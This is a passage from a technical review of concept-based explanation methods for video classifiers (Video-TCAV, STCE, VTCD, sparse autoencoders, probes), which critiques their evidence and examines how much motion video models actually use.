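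The experiment used a relative version of the TCAV score, in which a linear classifier separates each concept from the others in its group. The score is still the share of examples, here 30 tennis videos, for which the class score rises in the direction of the concept's vector.

With still clips, the three concepts were hard to tell apart from a random one in importance, especially in the early layers. With moving clips, they were clearly more important than the random concept in the later layers, and the random concept had almost no importance in the last. When Saha and colleagues compared the still and moving versions of a concept directly, the moving version was more important in most layers and was the only one with any importance in the last layer.

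That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the score counts how often a step towards the concept raises the class score and ignores the size of the increase. If a step towards "moving racket" raises the tennis score by a tiny amount in all 30 videos, the concept scores 100%. If the group contains only the two versions, a single boundary separates them, so their vectors point in opposite directions and a step that raises the class score along one lowers it along the other. A slight but consistent preference then gives one version 100% and the other 0%.

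The test also covered only one class and one network, and Saha and colleagues call for experiments on other networks. I would also test a class where movement should matter little, such as one that can be identified from a single frame. If the moving version scored higher there too, the method would probably be measuring something other than the network's use of motion.

### Is a frozen clip a fair control?

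The moving and frozen clips differ in more than movement, which the comparison assumes is the only difference. A frozen clip has no sensor noise, camera shake or frame-to-frame changes in padding width. The tracking also keeps the racket near the centre of the picture, which removes much of its path. The remaining motion is the racket's turning, the background sliding past behind it, and a flickering border.

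The clips also come from videos of the class being tested. A moving crop of a tennis player is nearly a tennis video, and last-layer features are close to the class decision. The vector from frozen crops to moving ones may therefore point towards tennis footage in general, which would raise the tennis score whether or not the network analyses the stroke.

Removing motion from a video can introduce other artefacts, and the results in *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang et al., 2018) suggest that these can inflate the estimated effect of motion. With methods designed to avoid such artefacts, the estimated effect was 6% on UCF101 and 5% on Kinetics, compared with 25% and 15% with cruder methods.

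A better control would keep the clip moving and change only how it moves, for example by shuffling or reversing the frames of the same padded crops. Another control would use moving crops of an unrelated object, such as a fork. If moving forks raised the tennis score as much as moving rackets, the vector would represent movement in general. The random concept partly controls for this, since Saha and colleagues drew it from a pool that included clips of dining and dancing.

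### STCE: clustering pieces of video

In Video-TCAV, the researcher has to think of the concepts. Ji, Wang and Kato (2023), in *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, let a clustering algorithm propose them. Their method, STCE, handles one class at a time:

1. It cuts each of 200 training videos into connected blocks of space and time, called supervoxels. A supervoxel might contain a swinging arm over several frames. The method makes three cuts per video, into 15, 50 and 80 blocks, and drops near-duplicates.
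2. It enlarges each block to the network's input size, fills the empty area with average grey, and records the features in a late layer.
3. It clusters the blocks into 25 groups and keeps the 40 blocks nearest the centre of each. Every group is a concept.
4. It computes a concept activation vector for each group, with clips from HMDB51 as the random examples. The group's score is again the share of the class's videos with a positive derivative.

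For the class "bending back", the two highest-ranked groups showed bending bodies and scored 0.94 and 0.89. The two lowest showed mainly background and scored 0.26 and 0.25. These groups look sensible to a person, but that doesn't establish that the network depends on them in this order.

Ji and colleagues tested the ranking of the groups by revealing them one after another in a blank video, and by blanking them out of the full video. They ran each test with the highest-ranked groups first, with the lowest-ranked first, and in random order. They trained three 3D convolutional networks on ten randomly chosen Kinetics classes and used 480 test videos. They repeated both tests on KTH with one network, C3D, once with 25 groups per class and once with 15 groups made from a coarser set of blocks.

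The next two tables give the percentage of videos classified correctly. Each cell lists the results for the top-ranked, random and lowest-ranked groups, in that order.

| Groups added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, Kinetics | 22.3 / 21.9 / 23.3 | 34.8 / 33.3 / 30.6 | 43.3 / 39.8 / 37.3 | 50.8 / 49.2 / 45.8 | 58.5 / 55.8 / 52.3 | 79.6 |
| R3D, Kinetics | 11.7 / 10.6 / 9.8 | 24.0 / 21.3 / 16.0 | 32.9 / 32.5 / 26.0 | 39.4 / 37.7 / 33.1 | 46.7 / 41.3 / 41.5 | 75.6 |
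| I3D, Kinetics | 23.3 / 25.8 / 25.4 | 37.9 / 37.5 / 37.5 | 46.9 / 46.0 / 47.3 | 54.4 / 52.7 / 51.5 | 61.9 / 56.7 / 55.8 | 85.6 |
| C3D, KTH, 25 groups | 21.2 / 19.4 / 17.3 | 23.5 / 23.5 / 18.8 | 29.4 / 25.3 / 21.0 | 39.2 / 28.3 / 25.3 | 46.2 / 32.9 / 31.9 | 91.3 |
| C3D, KTH, 15 groups | 35.5 / 27.7 / 22.9 | 54.4 / 43.9 / 34.1 | 66.6 / 59.7 / 48.4 | 69.5 / 67.4 / 65.8 | 73.8 / 71.8 / 68.4 | 91.3 |

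| Groups removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, Kinetics | 74.4 / 74.4 / 75.2 | 60.2 / 64.4 / 66.0 | 55.4 / 59.4 / 60.2 | 47.5 / 51.9 / 53.8 | 43.5 / 45.0 / 47.7 |
| R3D, Kinetics | 69.8 / 72.3 / 73.3 | 66.3 / 64.4 / 64.4 | 50.8 / 51.0 / 51.7 | 39.6 / 39.8 / 42.3 | 24.4 / 28.1 / 28.1 |
| I3D, Kinetics | 74.6 / 78.3 / 80.2 | 65.6 / 70.8 / 71.3 | 59.0 / 60.4 / 65.0 | 49.8 / 53.8 / 57.9 | 41.9 / 44.0 / 46.3 |
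| C3D, KTH, 25 groups | 89.9 / 90.5 / 90.5 | 84.9 / 89.8 / 89.8 | 81.1 / 86.7 / 89.5 | 76.8 / 82.0 / 86.4 | 70.5 / 74.7 / 81.2 |
| C3D, KTH, 15 groups | 89.7 / 90.5 / 91.4 | 86.1 / 88.9 / 89.9 | 78.1 / 78.7 / 85.8 | 66.9 / 73.9 / 78.9 | 59.7 / 69.2 / 71.7 |

### How good is the ranking?

For I3D on Kinetics, accuracy was 23.3% with the top group alone, 25.8% with a random group and 25.4% with the lowest group. If the ranking were accurate, the top group should have given the highest accuracy. With five groups, the top ones did, at 61.9%, compared with 56.7% for random groups and 55.8% for the lowest.

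These gaps amount to few videos. With one group, the random choice beat the top group by 12 videos out of 480, and with five groups the top choice beat the lowest by 29. All the versions were tested on the same videos, so the chance variation depends on how many videos one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If there were 100 such videos, chance would typically produce a net difference of about 10. On that assumption, the reversal with one group could easily be chance, while the lead of 29 is probably real. The top-ranked groups also came out ahead at five groups in every row of both tables, so the ranking contains some information.

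The ranking carries only weak information, though. I3D's accuracy depended far more on how much of the video it was given than on which groups ranked highest. Going from the single lowest-ranked group to the lowest five raised accuracy by 30 points, while using the top five instead of the lowest five added only 6. Ji and colleagues write that the lowest-ranked concepts "can offer very little information", but with the lowest five, I3D reached 90% of the accuracy it had with the top five. The ranking may show that one set of five groups is somewhat more useful than another, but it can't support a claim that the network relies mainly on the watch in "checking watch".

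The gaps are larger on KTH, where the top five of 25 groups gave 46.2% and the lowest five 31.9%. However, KTH's actors perform against a plain background, and Ji and colleagues note that the finer cut produces many background blocks. A patch of empty wall is obviously less useful than a person, even without a concept score. Comparing groups that cover equal areas would be a harder test of the ranking on both KTH and Kinetics.

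The grey filling causes a problem specific to video. Blanking out a moving arm leaves an arm-shaped grey hole that moves exactly as the arm did, so the arm's texture is gone but much of its motion is still visible. A removing test can therefore underestimate a motion concept's importance. The adding test can overestimate it, because the moving outline of a revealed block may supply motion that was hard to see in the original.

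Other ways of filling in removed content also have side effects. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, Wijayasingha (2026) removes whole frames and replaces each with the nearest earlier frame that remains. This avoids grey patches but freezes the movement, and he cites work in which carelessly duplicated frames substantially changed video classifiers' predictions.

His results also show that an adding test can separate rankings clearly. He ranked the frames of Something-Something V2 videos by repeatedly removing the one that V-JEPA 2 needed least. When he added frames back in the resulting order, the average probability of the predicted class was 0.78, against 0.57 for a random order. This ranking has an advantage because it was built using the model's outputs for the same video. The ranking from Grad-CAM reached only 0.51, less than the random order. Like STCE, Grad-CAM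 relies on derivatives, which describe the effect of a very small change, but adding a frame or a group is a large change.

### VTCD: following features through a transformer

STCE divides a video's pixels into blocks, which may not match any distinction that the network makes. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduces VTCD, which divides the network's features instead. Viewers compared VTCD with DANCE in the study described earlier.

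Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compare the patches of a video in different ways. For every head, VTCD joins neighbouring positions with similar features into tubes that extend through space and time. One tube might follow a cup across the picture. VTCD averages the features in each tube into one vector, then groups the tubes of 30 videos into concepts. It approximates each tube's vector as a weighted sum of concept centres, with no negative weights, and each centre is a weighted average of tube vectors. A person can therefore look at the regions of real videos behind each concept.

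To measure a concept's importance, VTCD masks it, which means setting the features in its regions to zero. Masking one concept at a time would miss concepts that can replace each other, like "bacon" and "fry bacon" in the cooking videos, and the heads of a transformer often carry similar information. VTCD therefore masks many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeats this thousands of times. The importance of concept i is

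s_i = (1/K) Σ_k (D_0 − D_k) · [i is in set k]

where K is the number of random sets, D_0 is the performance without masking and D_k the performance with set k masked. The bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network classifies correctly unless both "cup" and "hand on cup" are masked, and a third concept, "table", is irrelevant. There are eight possible sets of masked concepts, including the empty one. If each occurs once, the network fails for the two sets that contain both "cup" and "hand on cup", so each of these concepts scores 2/8 = 0.25. "Table" is in one of the failing sets and scores 1/8 = 0.125. The scores rank the concepts correctly, but they don't measure how much each one contributed, because the irrelevant concept scores above zero.

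Kowal and colleagues tested VTCD's ranking of concepts by importance on VideoMAE, trained to classify Something-Something V2. They removed concepts from most to least important and summarised the accuracy over the whole removal in one number, where lower is better. VTCD scored 0.094, and an older method with random crops and single masking scored 0.240. When they removed the least important concepts first, where higher is better, the scores were 0.625 and 0.300. Random crops with the new importance score got 0.157 in the first test and 0.607 in the second, so the scoring accounts for more of the improvement than the tubes do.

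This is better evidence of dependence than STCE's small gaps. But masking a tube removes everything in it, so a tube around a falling cup could matter because of the cup, its fall or both. For "dropping something into something", the top concept in VideoMAE covers the object until someone drops it, and then the object together with the container. The network may have found the dropping event, but features that distinguish a held object from an object in a container would produce the same regions. Running VTCD on frozen or shuffled versions of the clips would help to tell these two possibilities apart.

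### Which mechanisms do different networks share?

Kowal and colleagues also looked for concepts shared by four models. One, TCOW, learned to track hidden objects in synthetic videos. Two were versions of VideoMAE, one trained on action labels and the other only to reconstruct missing parts of videos. The fourth, InternVideo, learned to match images and videos with text. The researchers count concepts as shared if they cover the same regions of the same videos, which they measure by the overlap

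R = (area covered by all the concepts) / (area covered by at least one)

In the early layers, the researchers found concepts that divide the video by position and time, regardless of its content. In the middle layers, all four models had concepts that follow individual objects, and all but TCOW had concepts for hands. Some concepts in the deep layers represent events. Three models had a concept for a container before an object is dropped into it, and two had a concept for an object held in a hand until its release. The researchers identify InternVideo, which was trained mainly on images, as the exception.

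Researchers comparing four video models found 40 sets of four matching concepts, with an average overlap of 17.1%. They call this significant because the average over all possible sets was 0.6%. But they had kept only sets with an overlap above 15%, so the average had to exceed 15% whatever the concepts meant. A better comparison would count how many sets pass the threshold when one model's regions are assigned to the wrong videos. Some overlap is also likely in the early layers, because all four models receive the same kind of patch grid. The search used two Something-Something classes and 30 videos, which is little evidence for mechanisms described as universal in the paper's title.

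The tracking result is better supported because it was tested separately. Kowal and colleagues picked the concepts that best covered the labelled objects in one set of videos and used them to outline objects in new videos. The overlap with the correct outlines was 43 to 46% for the two VideoMAE versions and InternVideo, with InternVideo slightly ahead. So the concepts do follow objects, but the model trained mostly on images did this as well as the others, which suggests that following an object may require little more than recognising it in each frame.

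Finally, they used the importance scores to remove attention heads from VideoMAE. They chose six classes in which something spills, ranked the heads on training videos, and tested the pruned model on other videos. Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy on these classes from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by about a third. Removing half of them gave an accuracy of 37.8%. Evidently, the ranking can be used to find heads that are unnecessary for recognizing these classes.

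The rise in accuracy on spill videos is harder to interpret. Removing heads that support other classes makes the network more likely to predict "spill", which raises accuracy on these videos even if the network recognises spilling no better than before. The reported accuracy covers only the six classes. To tell whether recognition improved, we would also need to know how many videos of other classes the pruned network labels as spills.

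### Sparse autoencoders: a dictionary for every patch

A sparse autoencoder goes further than clustering by rewriting each feature vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to DINOv2, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, and to VideoMAE. Their dictionary has 6,144 entries for vectors of 768 numbers:

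z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c))

x̂ = W_d z + b

Here x is the feature vector of one patch, z holds the strength of each dictionary entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the 64 largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one entry. We used the same decomposition to read a temporal filter, but here the entries are learned instead of named concepts, and the residual is x − x̂. For DINOv2 on Something-Something V2, the reconstruction captured 45% of the variance, leaving 55% in the residual.

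People name an entry by looking at the clips in which it is strongest. One DINOv2 entry responds to flat surfaces, and another responds to the hand in clips of "pushing something off the table". Few entries are as specific to an action as the hand entry. Dokme and Vishwanath looked at the eight clips with the strongest response to each entry and found that the most common class accounted for only 1.4 of them on average, so the eight mostly come from different classes.

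They also checked a standard score for whether an entry has a single meaning, which measures how similar its top clips are. VideoMAE's entries scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36 when similarity was measured with each network's own features. When CLIP was used to measure similarity for both, all the variants scored 0.67 or 0.68, so most of the original difference came from how each network measures similarity. Whether 0.68 is high depends on the similarity CLIP gives for two randomly chosen clips.

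The main reported problem is flicker. The average correlation between a feature's value in one frame and its value in the next was 0.435 for raw DINOv2 features and 0.277 for the dictionary entries. TopK probably causes much of this. An entry that drops from 64th-strongest to 65th-strongest between frames disappears, even though the picture has hardly changed.

To reduce the flicker, they trained the dictionary with an added contrastive loss. It rewards similar entries for the same patch position in consecutive frames and dissimilar entries for different patches:

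L = −log [ exp(sim(z_(t,p), z_(t+1,p)) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_(t,p), z_(t+1,j)) / τ) ]

Here p is the position, j runs over the patches in the training batch, sim is the cosine similarity and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. They combined this loss with the Matryoshka grouping method, which trains a fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the features on its own. Accuracy in the table is for a linear classifier that predicts the action from the features.

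| DINOv2 features | Variance reconstructed | Frame-to-frame correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard dictionary | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With contrastive loss | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With loss and grouping | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for stability | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The contrastive loss alone recovered only about a seventh of the lost correlation and reduced the reconstructed variance by 13 points. Only the last version exceeded the raw features, and it left almost three quarters of the variance in the residual. Smoothing the entries after training worked no better, raising the correlation to 0.280 at most and reducing accuracy to about 7 or 8%.

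The small gains in accuracy don't depend on a meaningful dictionary either. Dokme and Vishwanath trained a version whose dictionary entries had fixed, random directions. It reconstructed the features much less well, but a classifier using it was right 19.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the learned dictionary.

### Does it matter which entries we remove?

To find out which dictionary entries matter, Dokme and Vishwanath set the ten with the largest weights in the linear classifier to zero. With the dictionary trained on the contrastive loss, accuracy dropped by 9.3 points, from 20.2% to 10.9%. Removing ten random entries had no such effect. With the standard dictionary, removing the top ten lowered accuracy by only 1 point. They conclude that the contrastive loss concentrates the predictive information in a few entries.

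Their other results suggest a different reading. Removing the top 50 entries lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, and removing the top 100 lowered it by 4.1. Removing more information can't by itself make accuracy recover. It is more likely that removing only ten entries upset the balance between positive and negative weights, and that removing more partly restored it. They did not retrain the classifier after each removal, which would have shown how much information the remaining entries contained.

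These weights also belong to a classifier that the researchers added for the test. DINOv2 doesn't recognise actions, so the experiment shows which entries are useful to that classifier, but not how a video network classifies actions. To learn that, researchers would have to put the altered features back into a network trained on actions and observe its output, much as VTCD does with its masks.

### Stability and change

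A stable entry is easier to follow through a video, but a motion feature has to change when the movement starts or stops. The door's openness readings from earlier were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which give a correlation of 0.44 between neighbouring frames by the usual formula. An entry that correctly marks the moment the door hits the wall might read 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which gives a correlation of −0.3. A low correlation can therefore mean either flicker or a brief event, and the average over all entries doesn't show which.

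The contrastive loss compares fixed positions, which makes the conflict worse for moving objects. If a ball rolls from one patch to the next, a correct "ball" entry has to switch off in the first patch and on in the second. The loss penalises this switch, whereas an unchanging wall satisfies it perfectly. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge the related problem of camera movement and think it explains the smaller gains on Kinetics. They suggest using optical flow to pair the right patches, though this would make their approach depend on another method.

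The loss could still allow a few entries that represent change. Each patch has 64 active entries, and if they are equally strong and one of them changes, the cosine similarity is still 63/64, or 0.98. Testing whether any such entries survive requires a different network, because DINOv2 processes each frame separately and so none of its entries can represent change. Its entry for "pushing something off the table" must be responding to how the hand looks in one frame.

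VideoMAE can represent change, and adding the contrastive loss barely changed accuracy on it. This is mildly reassuring, but many actions can be recognised from static cues, so overall accuracy might not fall much even if the dictionary lost motion entries. A more sensitive test would train dictionaries on VideoMAE with and without the contrastive loss, then compare their accuracy on pairs of actions such as opening and closing. If the contrastive loss removes motion entries, accuracy should fall on these pairs first.

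### Movement in more than one direction of feature space

Newer studies mostly look for properties chosen in advance. For example, *What, Where, and How* (2026) tests V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for camera movement, intuitive physics and unusual events. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) instead compresses V-JEPA 2's features into discrete symbols without choosing their meanings in advance.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) applied linear probes to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, using synthetic videos of a moving ball whose exact speed and direction were known. The probes could recover the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network.

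The researchers then trained a probe to predict the direction of movement, removed the part of the features it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before probes could no longer recover the direction. They also tried altering the features to make a decoder output a different direction. Changing the features along one probe's vector left an average error of more than 80 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. Changing them along all the probes' vectors brought the error below half a degree.

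A concept activation vector and an entry in a sparse dictionary are each a single direction in feature space. Either might correctly indicate "moving left" while capturing only a small part of what the network represents about leftward movement. If removing that vector leaves the output unchanged, we can't conclude that the network ignores the direction of movement, because dozens of other vectors carry the same information. The derivative in Video-TCAV is less vulnerable to this problem, since its sign can be right even when its size is small.

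Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that a single vector is enough for another property, whether the events in a video are physically possible. He trained a linear probe on layer 5 of VideoMAE and added its weight vector to the features, after which the probe classified every video as impossible. A large enough addition must produce this result, because adding a probe's weight vector to its input always raises its score. Adding the vector in earlier layers also worked, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. Adding it after layer 5 had no effect, and Alam takes this as evidence that the physics representation is localised. But he measured the effect at layer 5, and changes to later layers can't affect layer 5.

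A high probe score can also come from a static cue. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), a probe on the features of SigLIP, an image encoder, identified the direction of movement with 97.4% accuracy, nearly as well as a probe on the features of the video encoder V-JEPA. The object's position at the start of the clip was enough to infer where it would go, so neither probe needed motion features.

Joseph and colleagues test more convincingly whether movement matters, by interfering with the network's computation and leaving the concept vectors unchanged. At the depth where direction becomes readable, some attention heads concentrate on patches close together in space and time. When the researchers suppressed this local attention, the quality of the direction readout (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy at telling possible from impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy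 at classifying photographs hardly changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. A general disruption of the network would probably have lowered accuracy on photographs too.

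## How much motion do video classifiers use?

If a classifier recognises "playing tennis" from the court and the racket alone, a faithful explanation will contain no movement, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the method missed a motion concept. An explanation that showed this classifier responding to a swinging arm would be wrong, but it would satisfy most people. So we need to know how much movement a classifier uses before we judge an explanation by the movement in it.

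A direct way to test whether a classifier uses motion is to change the movement in a video, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. Probing the encoder can't settle the question, because a classifier can ignore information that its encoder contains. In practice, changing the movement always alters something else too, so the results are harder to interpret than they seem.

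### Freezing and shuffling the frames

Freezing a video means repeating one frame for its whole length. Shuffling keeps all the frames but puts them in random order. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026), the researchers use both to split a model's accuracy:

multi-frame gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy on one repeated frame

order gain = accuracy on the full video − accuracy on shuffled frames

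Suppose a classifier gets 70% of full videos right, 66% of shuffled ones and 55% of frozen ones. Its multi-frame gain is 15 points and its order gain is 4, so 11 points come from seeing more frames in any order. Those 11 points may have nothing to do with movement, because a telling object such as a racket could be out of view in the repeated frame. The researchers repeat the first frame and call an item motion-dependent if a model gets it right only from the full video. That label would also cover a video in which the object the model needs appears only after the first frame.

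Shuffling doesn't remove movement so much as replace it. If we shuffle the door readings from earlier into 0.5, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.8, the door filter gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it still reports some opening. Freezing only part of a clip has a similar side effect. Mänttäri and colleagues give each frame x_t a mask value m_t between 0 and 1 and replace the frame with

x′_t = (1 − m_t) x_t + m_t x′_(t−1)

The method searches for a short, unbroken mask that lowers the class score as much as possible, to find the frames the network relied on most. A mask value of 1 repeats the previous frame. But the video jumps when a frozen stretch ends. Freezing the middle three frames of the door clip gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, which raises the filter's highest output from 0.6 to 1.

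Networks trained on normal videos have never seen such jumps, so accuracy can drop because the clip looks strange. To address this, Huang and colleagues (2018) generated substitute frames and carefully chose which real ones to keep, and their estimate of motion's effect fell sharply.

Another solution is to train the network on shuffled clips as well. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) reports this for two video networks that identify basketball players by their free throws. Training and testing on shuffled frames lowered accuracy only moderately with ordinary video, but much more with silhouettes, which hide the face and the jersey. The order of the movements therefore helps to identify a player, but it matters much less when the face and jersey are visible.

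A small drop in accuracy can also mislead, because the accuracy that remains includes lucky guesses. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a video language model, kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after shuffling. If a model scores 60% on four-option questions and keeps 82% of that, it gets 49%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the model has lost 11 of the 35 points it had scored above chance, or almost a third.

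A small change in accuracy can also hide a larger change in individual answers, as *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out. If shuffling the frames makes 13 answers in 100 wrong and happens to correct 10 others, accuracy falls by only 3 points although 23 answers changed. In that study, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37% of 105 questions about colliding objects correctly with the frames in order and 40% with the frames shuffled. The difference is three questions, which is little evidence of whether frame order matters.

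### Playing the video backwards

Reversing a video keeps all its frames and, unlike shuffling them, leaves the movement smooth. Mänttäri and colleagues reversed all their test videos and measured how the F1 score changed. On Something-Something V2, the 3D network I3D fell from 0.43 to 0.09 and a recurrent network fell from 0.23 to 0.05. On KTH, I3D fell only from 0.86 to 0.80 and the recurrent network from 0.84 to 0.78.

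Mänttäri and colleagues suggest that KTH's actions are easy to tell apart by their spatial features. That is plausible, but a network that relied entirely on hand movement could also recognise reversed clips of KTH's waving, clapping and boxing, because these actions look much the same backwards. Reversing a clip therefore tests whether a classifier uses the direction of movement, not how it uses speed, rhythm or the path of a limb.

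On Something-Something, by contrast, a lower score on reversed videos can be a sign of success, because many reversed actions belong to another class. The classifier's new predictions are more informative than the score. Lee and colleagues examined these predictions for DANCE, which classified a reversed bow as a burpee.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, did this for four encoders of similar size. They froze each encoder and trained the same kind of probe on it. V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, had learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 had learned to reconstruct pixels, and VideoPrism had learned mainly by matching videos with text. The researchers scored each encoder on reversed clips from Something-Something V2 as follows:

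score = r × (1 − c)

Here r is the share of changed predictions that switched to the opposite action, and c is the cosine similarity between the features of the original and reversed clips. The V-JEPA encoders scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism.

These ratios probably exaggerate the differences. VideoPrism's features are all similar to one another, with a cosine above 0.77 even between a real clip and pure noise, so its 1 − c is always small. Accuracy on normal clips also differed, from 63.6% for V-JEPA 2.1 and 61.6% for V-JEPA 2 to 43.5% for VideoMAEv2 and 20.6% for VideoPrism. If a model misclassifies the original clip, we have no reason to expect it to predict the opposite action for the reversed one. A fairer comparison would use only the clips that all four encoders classify correctly, and would report r by itself.

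### Putting people in front of the wrong background

Shuffling and reversal show whether a classifier uses the order of frames, but not what it uses instead. In 2022, Jihoon Chung, Yu Wu and Olga Russakovsky introduced the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) to test whether classifiers rely on the scene. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes the three versions of a video that HAT makes. One has only the background, with the people painted over, another has only the people, and the third places the people in front of a background from a different class, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court.

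*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested several kinds of model on the swapped videos. Slow-Only, a convolutional video network, predicted the person's action in 11.7% of them and the background's action in 26.2%. It predicted another Kinetics class in the remaining 62%, so the swap seems to have caused errors besides predicting the background's action.

The effect depends heavily on the background. Given one frame of a person in front of a weather map, CLIP chose "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. The background never led it to choose "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many places. An explanation of a single classifier based on scene concepts could therefore be nearly complete for one class and useless for another.

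In another experiment with 50 classes, Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on people cut out of their surroundings. The table shows the percentages of ordinary and swapped videos for which each version gave the stated answer.

| Training videos | Correct on ordinary videos | Person's action on swapped videos | Background's action on swapped videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 |
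| People only | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 |

The second network is about equally accurate on ordinary and swapped videos, as expected if it gets no information about the background. It predicts the background's action about as often as random guessing among 50 classes would. The complete network does much better on ordinary videos, but the wrong background makes it misclassify actions it could otherwise have recognised.

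None of this measures motion directly. A single frame of a cut-out person still shows their posture, clothes and perhaps an object such as a violin. Zhou and colleagues found that InternVL3, a video language model, relied less on the background when it received more frames, and they attribute this to the temporal information. But more frames also show more postures. Shuffling the extra frames would distinguish the two explanations.

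Computer-generated videos avoid the pasted edges. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) used them to show the same movements in an autumn park, a city square and a stadium. The park consistently shifted the classifiers' predictions towards a few actions, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. DANCE's motion scores need a similar experiment that records concept scores instead of class predictions.

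### Counting static and dynamic units

The tests so far use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) examines the responses inside the network to pairs of videos that share either their static content or their dynamics. A unit (one number in a layer) encodes static information if it responds similarly to videos with the same appearance but different movement, and dynamic information if it responds similarly to videos with the same movement but different appearance. The paper uses mutual information to compare the two responses in each pair.

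Most of the networks examined were biased towards static information, as were some datasets that people had assumed to be about movement. The exceptions were certain two-stream networks with connections between the streams. Some units encoded both static and motion information, so a concept method that named such a unit "arm swing" would describe only part of what it does.

The extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), defines a layer's bias as the percentage of its units that encode each kind of information. This counts every unit equally, even though some may affect the prediction more than others. If a layer has 90 static units and 10 dynamic ones, but the predicted class depends mostly on those 10, the classifier uses more motion than the count suggests.

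### Speed and direction in recent encoders

Joseph and colleagues used probes to show that recent encoders contain a good deal of information about speed and direction. Their probes for physical events were most accurate in the middle third of the network and got worse towards the output, so a classifier attached to the last layer may receive less information than the encoder computed. They also trained probes to recognise Something-Something actions and to detect shuffled videos. Shuffle detection improved sharply at the depth where direction becomes readable, but action recognition did not. Apparently, a classifier can get many of these actions right without the kind of global order that shuffle detection needs, even though Something-Something is the dataset researchers most often choose for testing motion.

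*V-JEPA-LM* traces information about playback speed from the encoder to the final answer, using 540 three-choice questions about clips that show the same footage at two speeds. A linear probe on the frozen V-JEPA features was right 86.7% of the time. A probe placed after the layers that translate these features for a language model was still right 83.5% of the time. The language model itself scored 33.7%, about the 33.3% expected from guessing, and 89% of the time it gave the same answer when the researchers changed the speeds. After training that included videos whose answers depend only on such changes, it scored 92.8%.

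The model's features contained information about speed, but the model didn't use it. A concept predictor for "fast movement" fitted to those features would have scored well but would not have helped explain the model's answers.

The researchers also measured whether a change of speed shifts the features in the same way for every video, as a single concept vector requires. If d is the shift for one video, with its sign set so that all the shifts refer to the same change, their measure is

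κ = |average of d|² / average of |d|²

A κ of 1 means that all videos shift by the same vector. For speed, κ was 0.0016 for the image encoder SigLIP, 0.080 for a large V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and 0.167 for a giant one. So V-JEPA has a shared "faster" vector, but it accounts for only 8 to 17% of the squared shift. A concept activation vector for speed would leave out most of the change in the features.

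The result also depends on the type of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tested V-JEPA encoders on pairs of physics videos. Linear probes reached about 43 to 48%, small neural networks 72 to 88%, and probes with attention over time more than 93%. Most concept predictors are linear, so they could miss motion information that a classifier with a temporal module can use. But the strongest probes may compute part of the answer themselves, so their success doesn't show that the encoder had already computed it.

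### MoTIF's order tests

Knab and colleagues tested whether the order of the windows affects the class that MoTIF, a concept model, predicts from its concept scores. They used artificial and real data. The artificial set has 1,989 sequences in five classes that differ in how the values change over time: rising, falling, U-shaped, inverted U and periodic. For every dataset, they trained on sequences in the correct order and shuffled the windows at test time. The tests on real videos used a Perception Encoder (PE-L/14) and the concept bank from GPT-5. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges where they report them.

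| Data | Model | Correct order | Shuffled | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | MoTIF | 87.0 | 21.1 | 65.9 |
| Artificial sequences | Time-averaged bottleneck | 35.5 | 35.5 | 0 |
| Something-Something V2 | MoTIF | 30.0 | 26.9–27.4 | 2.6–3.1 |
| HMDB51 | MoTIF | 79.9 | 77.1–78.5 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Breakfast | MoTIF | 87.3 | 85.2–86.6 | 0.7–2.1 |
| UCF101 | MoTIF | 94.7 | 94.5–94.6 | 0.1–0.2 |

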